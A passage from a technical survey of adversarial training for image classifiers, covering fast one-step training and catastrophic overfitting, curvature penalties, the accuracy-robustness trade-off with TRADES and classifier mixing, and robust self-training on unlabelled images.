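| Zhang and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 2,713 | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| | Free, m = 8 | 1 | 667 | 86.3% | 47.0% |
| | YOPO-5-3 | 5 | 476 | 86.7% | 48.0% |
| Wong and colleagues | PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 69 | 82.5% | 50.7% |
| | Free, m = 8 | 1 | 21 | 78.4% | 46.2% |
| | One step, random start | 2 | 12 | 83.8% | 46.1% |

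In Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, one-step training came out 4.6 points behind PGD training with the same techniques, although they described it as just as effective. On ImageNet at 2/255, it matched the robust accuracy of free training (43.4% against 43.3%) in 12 hours instead of 52, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A random start does not always protect one-step training. When Wong and colleagues lengthened the step to 16/255, which pushes every change to the edge of the budget, robust accuracy was 0.0% again. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network first gains real robustness, but within an epoch or two (one or two passes through the training data) its accuracy under PGD collapses to about zero, while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. The collapse also occurs on the training images, unlike robust overfitting,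 which is a gradual decline on test images only.

Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch after each epoch, and stopped training when accuracy dropped suddenly. Stopping early preserved 38.9% robust accuracy for the zero start and 40.4% for the long step, though clean accuracy was only about 71%.

Their first explanation for the collapse was that the training perturbations lacked variety. When FGSM starts from zero, it either moves a pixel value up or down by exactly ε or leaves it unchanged, so the network is never trained on changes of intermediate size. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes did tend to lie further inside the budget.

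A more general explanation is that the loss is locally non-linear. One step finds the worst change only if the loss rises roughly in a straight line across the allowed set. Suppose the loss climbs from 0.1 at the original image to 3 halfway to the edge of the budget, then drops back to 0.1 at the edge. FGSM jumps to the edge and misses the error that PGD finds by stopping halfway. Training on FGSM examples can therefore lead to a form of gradient masking, in which the training loss falls because the loss surface bends, without the network becoming robust.

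Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the bending as the largest gap between the true loss and its straight-line prediction:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{T}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|$$

On CIFAR-10, γ was around 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Robust accuracy was 0.0% with one or two steps and 45.9% with four. Wong and colleagues succeeded with one step, however, so the number of steps alone does not determine the outcome. Step size and starting point also matter.

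If non-linearity causes the collapse, keeping the loss close to linear should prevent it. Gradient alignment, which Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed in 2020, adds a penalty of one minus the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines one-step training with a rescaled step and a penalty on the error of a linear approximation to the loss at the attacked image. Other remedies change the attack's starting noise or its step size.

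### Penalising curvature directly

A penalty on the curvature of the loss can also replace training on attacked images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that adversarial training sharply reduces this curvature around each image, and asked whether reducing it by other means would make a model equally robust.

Their theoretical argument uses a quadratic approximation of the loss. If the loss has slope g and curvature ν in the attacker's direction, moving a distance r raises it by about gr + ½νr². If the slope is 1 and an error requires the loss to rise by 1, the attacker must move a distance of 1 with no curvature, 0.5 with a curvature of 4, and a third with a curvature of 12. For the general case, they proved upper and lower bounds on the smallest harmful change, and both shrink as the largest curvature grows.

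Computing the curvature in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image would be too slow. Their method, CURE, checks one direction z, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1, because curvature tends to be high there. It adds to the ordinary loss a multiple of

$$L_r=\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x\ell(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where h is a small distance. If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradients match and the penalty is zero. The penalty takes two backward passes, and the researchers applied it for only 20 epochs to networks that had already had ordinary training. A wide CIFAR-10 network reached 83.1% clean and 41.4% robust accuracy, both about four points below PGD training. An attack that uses no gradients did no better than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking.

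Qin and colleagues started from an inequality. By the definition of γ, no change within the budget can move the loss by more than the straight-line prediction plus γ:

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta^{T}\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

Their local linearity regularisation (LLR) therefore penalises both terms. It searches for the change δ* at which the straight-line prediction is most wrong, and minimises

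$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|\delta^{*T}\nabla_x\ell(x)|$$

where λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. The search still needs gradient steps, but two can suffice. With two steps and only the γ penalty, a CIFAR-10 network kept 44.5% robust accuracy, whereas two-step adversarial training left 0%. This is strong support for the non-linearity explanation, because the two methods differed in what the steps maximised and not in how many there were.

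On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU cores, while adversarial training with 30 steps took 36 hours. On the first 1,000 test images, LLR reached 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. At 16/255, robust accuracy was about 6% for both methods, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

On CIFAR-10 the ranking depended on the attack. Under an untargeted attack, PGD training scored 55.3% and LLR 55.0%. When Qin and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, PGD training fell to 49.8% and LLR to 52.8%. One published CURE network scored 37.6% under the same attack.

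These results do not necessarily contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. A linear loss is dangerous only where its slope is steep, and curvature adds a further rise that cannot be predicted from the gradient at the original image.

### Cheap training in 2025 and 2026

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse more closely by repeating plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saving the weights every 25 batches. The collapse, which looks sudden from one epoch to the next, took about 75 batches. In a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, as the non-linearity explanation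 predicts. Robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% and showed no sign of the collapse, so a low-compute check needs a strong enough attack.

To find out why training does not recover, Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of recent weights, which stayed robust. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but about 70% of the robustness disappeared. The training loss therefore barely pushes the weights back towards the robust ones. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best. This does not work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too, so he combined it with penalties that keep the outputs for clean and attacked images close.

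Other explanations of the collapse describe what the network learns. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsing network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a hidden trigger pattern. These accounts are compatible with the non-linearity explanation, and none has replaced it.

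Pan lists AutoAttack scores for about 20 low-compute methods, mostly from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026). All the networks below are ResNet-18s, and the perturbation budget is 8/255. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, so if a run collapsed late in training, its score reflects its robustness before the collapse.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
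| One step, zero start | 37.3% | 16.6% |
| One step, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% |
| Free | 44.3% | 21.8% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% |
| Gradient alignment | 48.0% | 25.4% |
| LIET (2025), best earlier cheap method | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% |

Free training still matches plain PGD training, and Awad and colleagues used it for their robust networks in 2025. The random start of 2020 has proved unreliable, as its CIFAR-10 scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across runs. The best fast methods now match PGD training with averaged weights, and Pan's takes about one hour where PGD training takes two. Pan's method uses resets triggered by the score on held-out images. Two of his four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets and none did with them, but Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true failure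 rate with resets could still be as high as 53%. The resets also can't catch a collapse that leaves the held-out score high, as happened in one run of the underlying method that lost its robustness on the test images.

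## The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. Adversarial training can also help, possibly because attacked images are extra training examples with correct labels. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that it raises accuracy on unaltered images when training images are scarce, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images, and with the full training set the robust networks were less accurate than ordinary ones.

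Networks that differ in design show a similar pattern. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. The ℓ∞ change needed to fool a network shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, according to a curve fitted to the results. This may be because a network has to react to fine details to tell similar dog breeds apart, and an attacker can alter such details with small changes to the image.

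### A task on which the two goals conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. They used a classification task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy, where η is small, and variance 1.

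With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

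The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2η,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1−p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

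The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones. This happens on about 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are nearly always right, and on about 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. With a budget of 2η, the attacker can make the two kinds of disagreement look exactly alike, so the classifier has to treat them the same way. If it follows the strong feature in a fraction q of disagreements, its clean error is about 0.05q and its robust accuracy is about 0.95q, which is 19 times as large. For example, a clean error of 1% means q = 0.2 and a robust accuracy of 19%.

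Training determines which features a classifier uses. Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy on this task. They assumed a slightly larger η for this result, at least 4/√d. With adversarial training, clean and robust accuracy are both p. Linear classifiers behaved similarly on MNIST, where ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were barely related to the label, while adversarial training gave them no weight. Ordinary training on only the pixels that were well correlated with the label also produced a robust classifier.

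### TRADES

A developer who has to give up some accuracy would at least like to choose how much. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method for this purpose and called it TRADES. (They are not the YOPO team, whose first author has the same surname.) They began by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under attack, into two parts:

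$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change, of size up to ε, can push across its decision boundary. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 53.0%. The difference, 40.3%, was the boundary error, so most failures under attack involved images that the network classified correctly without one.

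"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the conflict with a single input x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The range is divided into intervals of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, labels every interval correctly, so its natural error is 0. But every point lies within ε of an interval with the other label, so its boundary and robust errors are both 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no decision boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 1/2. The example is extreme because the attacker can move any input to a point where the true label is different. Researchers choose perturbation budgets for images to avoid this.

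Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so TRADES replaces both parts with a smooth loss L:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big\{ L\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big\}$$

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and f(x′) is its output for an attacked copy. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the two outputs and does not involve the label. PGD training has only one term, comparing the attacked output with the label. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form limits how far robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error, and that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution. They extended the method to more classes but did not extend the proof.

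TRADES finds x′ with PGD, adjusted to start from a copy of the clean image with very faint random noise. The noise is needed because at the clean image itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient of the second term is zero. On CIFAR-10, the attack then takes ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031.

The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues varied it on small networks, with a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST:

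| Weight 1/λ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points. Increasing it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, gaining robustness reduced clean accuracy very little.

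With a wide network and a weight of 6 on its robustness term, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best earlier defence, PGD training, had 87.3% and 47.0%. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered TRADES's robust accuracy only to 56.4%. But Rice and colleagues later showed that PGD training with early stopping does as well as TRADES. Stronger attacks also reduced TRADES's robust accuracy further.

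TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used small photographs in 200 classes. The five best entries from the contest's attack track tried to fool each model with access only to its predicted labels. The organisers scored each model by the average ℓ2 size of the smallest change that caused an error. The TRADES entry finished 11.4% ahead of the runner-up, out of about 2,000 submissions.

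### When TRADES overstates its robustness

The network can lower the second term of the loss by giving stable outputs, as intended, or by making the loss surface so rugged that the training attack fails to find a harmful change. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that such rugged surfaces are common under some settings. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and changed only the random seed. One run scored 24.4% under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a normal difference. Another scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, so choosing between the two by PGD accuracy would have favored the far weaker network.

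Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, caused most of the drop in accuracy in the second run. An attacker with access to gradients should do better than one without, so this result suggests gradient masking. The training records also suggest it, because in some epochs the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, much as FGSM-trained networks do.

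Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings and counted a run as a failure if PGD accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. With a weight of 1, all ten runs failed at every batch size and learning rate they tried. With a weight of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten failed with 128 images per batch, seven with 256 and none with 512. With a weight of 6, no more than one run in ten failed at any setting. Failures were also more likely on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The headline result of 2019 used a weight of 6 on CIFAR-10, where failures were less likely, but lowering the weight to protect clean accuracy increases the risk. Some networks recovered on their own later in training. For the others, Li and colleagues suggest monitoring how well the attack converges and adding random noise to the images when it converges poorly.

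### Is the trade-off inherent?

The two constructed tasks show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but photographs may not resemble either task. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images from different classes are. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest such pair differs by 0.212 in ℓ∞, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. The smallest ratio was about three, on a set of house-number photographs, after they removed one duplicated image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Test images were just as far from training images of other classes.

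If the classes are separated, a perfect robust classifier exists. Suppose that any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. A change smaller than r cannot alter the answer, because the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. On CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.1, more than three times the budget. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and not from the data. They pointed out that the classes in the task of Tsipras and colleagues are not separated in this way, because normal distributions overlap and the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

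The argument has two gaps. It must hold for every possible image of each class, but a data set contains only a sample, so rare ambiguous images could still exist. It also does not show that a network of practical size can represent the classifier, let alone learn it. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proved that some separated classes require exponentially large networks, even for good accuracy on clean inputs. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary networks evidently classify photographs well, but it means that separation alone does not guarantee that a network of practical size will suffice. Tsipras and colleagues had also acknowledged that a perfect classifier might exist for a given benchmark, but argued that today's models might still get part of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when adversarial training removes those features.

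Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the difficulty lies in generalisation. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was correct on about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. They added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Adding it to TRADES with a weight of 6 raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy about the same. With PGD training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robustness.

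*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) also attributed the trade-off to limited data. It argued that when people cannot see a change, they are both accurate and robust classifiers, so the task itself does not force a trade-off. It used linear regression to show how extra examples can increase error even when every label is correct. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 0. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the method picks the smallest, (0, 0, 0). If the example (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct value, y = 1, the smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 0). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, but the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. If x₂ varies much more than x₁, with average squares of 10 and 1, the expected squared error rises from 1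 to 2.75. With enough varied examples this harm disappears, because only the true weights fit them all.

On CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as Raghunathan and colleagues added labelled images. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, in which more data put robust networks at a disadvantage. Unlabelled images gave a clearer benefit. When an ordinary network labelled 500,000 extra images for robust training, TRADES improved from 84.0% to 89.7% clean accuracy and from 55.4% to 63.1% robust accuracy. Both could not have risen together if the trade-off were fixed. However, ordinary training without the extra images still had higher clean accuracy, at 95.2%.

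Theorists were still publishing results on both sides in October 2026. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. They proved that, under mild conditions on the data, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times ε of the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε if it has corners. The distance between the two boundaries therefore vanishes as ε shrinks to zero. Their result for finite data is much less encouraging, because the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of input values. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, that number would have thousands of digits. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for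 Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for one simplified kind of transformer, adversarial training leaves a fixed excess error on clean data even with unlimited data, except in a special case.

These theorems do not contradict one another, because they assume different data and different classifiers. For photographs at the usual perturbation sizes, the measured distances between classes and the gains from unlabelled images both support the view of Yang and colleagues, but nobody has yet trained the classifier they argue should exist.

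### The cost in 2026

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not the accuracy of an ordinary model of the same design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for all 186 models in RobustBench, which date from 2018 to 2024. The gaps below are in percentage points of clean accuracy, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to same or similar design | Gap to same design only | Gap to best ordinary model |
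|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |

The mean loss of clean accuracy relative to a matched design thus ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points. Bunzel could match 184 of the models, but for 94 of them he found no published figure for the exact design and used a related one. Leaving those out narrows the range to 4.0–14.0 points, though the CIFAR-100 figure is then based on only ten models. Even an exact match does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because about a quarter of the CIFAR models with an ℓ∞ budget used additional training data, which tends to raise clean accuracy and so hides part of the loss.

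The averages also include old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. Only two cases in the collection beat their matched ordinary baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

Another way to recover clean accuracy is to combine the outputs of two networks. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) mixes the output probabilities of a standard network and a robust one. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) found that this works better than mixing the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Probabilities, unlike raw scores, cannot exceed 1, which limits how much a fooled standard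 network can contribute.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) improved the method without training either network further. The mixture gives the robust network a weight α of at least ½ and the standard network the rest. It works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images.

Suppose that α is 0.75 and that the standard network puts all its probability on one class. On a clean photograph of a cat, the standard network correctly gives "cat" 1, but the robust network gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.40. The mixture gives "cat" 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55 and "dog" 0.34, so it classifies the photograph correctly. On an attacked photograph of a cat, the standard network gives "dog" 1, but the robust network gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.15. The mixture gives "cat" 0.53 and "dog" 0.36, so it is correct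 again. In general, the mixture chooses the robust network's top class whenever that class leads every other by more than (1−α)/α, which is one-third here.

MixedNUTS widens the difference in confidence by transforming the robust network's raw scores. It rescales them, pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power. This increases the top score's lead when it is large and reduces it when it is small. The transformation has three adjustable numbers. After a single run of a strong attack on the robust network, a search over 512 combinations of these numbers takes seconds on a laptop.

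On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust model and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy, measured under AutoAttack and attacks designed for the mixture. That is a gain of about nine points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, a classifier that starts by reading only the strong feature loses 19 points of robustness for each extra point of clean accuracy. The robust networks of 2024 were evidently not at a limit of that kind.

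On CIFAR-10, the mixture reached 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, it comes closer to the best ordinary model than any other entry at 8/255. Users can shift the balance after training by changing α, but they must run two networks on every image.

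## More training data, labelled, unlabelled and generated

An adversarially trained network can withstand nearly every attack on its training images and still fail on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with PGD until it fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly. Its accuracy was about 50 points lower on attacked test images, at 47%, but about 87% on unaltered test images, so most of the failure to generalise appeared only under attack. Early stopping narrows the gap but does not close it. The usual remedy is a larger training set.

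### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues calculated the number of examples for an artificial task, the Gaussian model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

where θ* is an unknown vector of length √d, z is standard normal noise in each of d coordinates, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough for ordinary learning. The learner sets w = yx, predicts the sign of w·x for new inputs, and with high probability has an error rate of at most 1%.

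Against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the number of examples n that a learner needs lies between two limits:

$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ε is at most ¼ but not tiny. Below the lower limit, every learning algorithm has a robust error of almost one-half, about the same as guessing.

A numerical example shows how extra training examples help against an attacker. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ* is 1, and σ = 5. The weights learned from one example average 1, with a standard deviation of 5. For a new positive input, the errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel, and w·x averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the prediction is almost always right. But an attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and in that sum the errors do not cancel.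 The average absolute weight is about 4.07, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,170, more than its average value. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the standard deviation of the weights falls to 1.6 and the average absolute weight to 1.5. The same attack then lowers the score by about 3,760, leaving an average of 6,240, more than six times the score's standard deviation.

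Averaging n examples leaves an error of about σ/√n in each weight, so the attack reduces the signal, d, by roughly εdσ/√n. This reduction is smaller than the signal itself once n exceeds about ε²σ². Since σ grows as d^(1/4), the number of examples needed grows as ε²√d.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the data, and photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. In a second model of the data, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first replaces each coordinate with its sign removes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no more examples than ordinary learning. MNIST's nearly black-and-white digits resemble this model, and adding such a threshold to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of images it needed.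 Mądry and colleagues also found such thresholds in their own network.

### Why the extra images need few labels

Photographs are cheap to collect, but labelling them takes people's time. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error of a classifier f much as TRADES does, into mistakes on the original image x and answers that an attacked image x′ can change:

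$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \Pr[f(x)\neq y] \;+\; \Pr[\text{some allowed } x' \text{ has } f(x')\neq f(x)]$$

Only the first term involves the true label. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images already makes that term small, and researchers can estimate and reduce the second term on any suitable photographs, labelled or not. TRADES itself used only labelled images.

Two other groups reached the same idea independently within weeks. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) published *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) published *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* All three groups proved that, in the Gaussian model, unlabelled examples can supply almost all the data that robust learning needs. Uesato and colleagues showed that one labelled example and a multiple of ε²√d unlabelled ones suffice.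 Their learner trains a first classifier on the labelled example, uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled examples, and then averages those examples as before.

Many of the guessed labels are wrong, but they are still useful. If a third are wrong, each wrongly labelled example cancels a correctly labelled one, so the average keeps a third of its signal and still points in the right direction. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights, and more examples average away the noise. Carmon and colleagues proved guarantees that require 72 times as many examples with guessed labels as with true ones, however large d is. Zhai and colleagues instead find the direction in which the unlabelled points vary most and use one label to decide which end is positive. Their proof requires a number of points proportional to d, which is far more than √d.

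### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the idea into a method for deep networks, called robust self-training:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Use it to predict a label, called a pseudo-label, for every extra image.
3. Train a new network on both sets with a robust method, here TRADES, treating the pseudo-labels as true.

The first network never faces an attack, so ordinary training suits it best. Robust training has to happen in the third step. When Carmon and colleagues used ordinary training in that step too, the final network had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

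The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which the makers of CIFAR-10 took the images they labelled. Most of the collection fits none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a selection network with an eleventh class for "none of these". They took the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each real class, excluding any close to a test image. The network trained with these 500,000 extra images had a robust accuracy of 62.5% at 8/255 under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network.

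The first 100,000 images gave about half of that gain. Images from outside the ten classes reduced the benefit, but a set in which half the images were irrelevant still helped. Training on only 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than training on all 50,000 labelled images alone. Raghunathan and colleagues later measured gains in clean and robust accuracy at every size of labelled set, and the gains were largest where labelled images were fewest.

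A test on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, measured how much extra training images help with and without their true labels. SVHN has a core set of 73,000 training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. Training on the core set gave 75.3% robust accuracy at 4/255. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead raised it only slightly more, to 86.4%.

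### Comparing the parallel results

Uesato and colleagues tested two ways of supplying the missing labels. One takes fixed pseudo-labels from an ordinary network, much as Carmon and colleagues did. The other compares the network's output on an attacked image with its current output on the clean image, so the target changes during training. Combining the two worked best. With labels for 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and no other data, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images from the same dataset raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those images kept their true labels. Robust accuracy fell by less than ten points when half the pseudo-labels were wrong.

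Their results with new photographs were less clear-cut. They added 200,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images to the full CIFAR-10 training set and used the same 34-layer network design as TRADES. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points under a 20-step attack, but by only 0.8 under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. Most of their headline gain of 3.7 points under MultiTargeted came from increasing the depth to 106 layers. The extra data and the extra depth are linked, however, because the 34-layer network could no longer fit the larger training set well.

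With 500,000 images, their 34-layer network did worse than TRADES under the MultiTargeted attack, and they blamed the larger share of irrelevant images. They had selected images by the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which may have filtered out fewer of these than the eleventh class did. Carmon and colleagues did not use MultiTargeted, so their gain of seven points is not directly comparable.

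Zhai and colleagues hid the labels of most CIFAR-10 training images rather than adding new photographs. Their method treats the network's current prediction for an unlabelled image as its label. It gained 3.0 points with 5,000 labels left and 5.0 points with 10,000. These gains came from training with seven attack steps per image. A single step left almost no robustness, so unlabelled images do not make up for a weak training attack.

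### Adversarial pre-training

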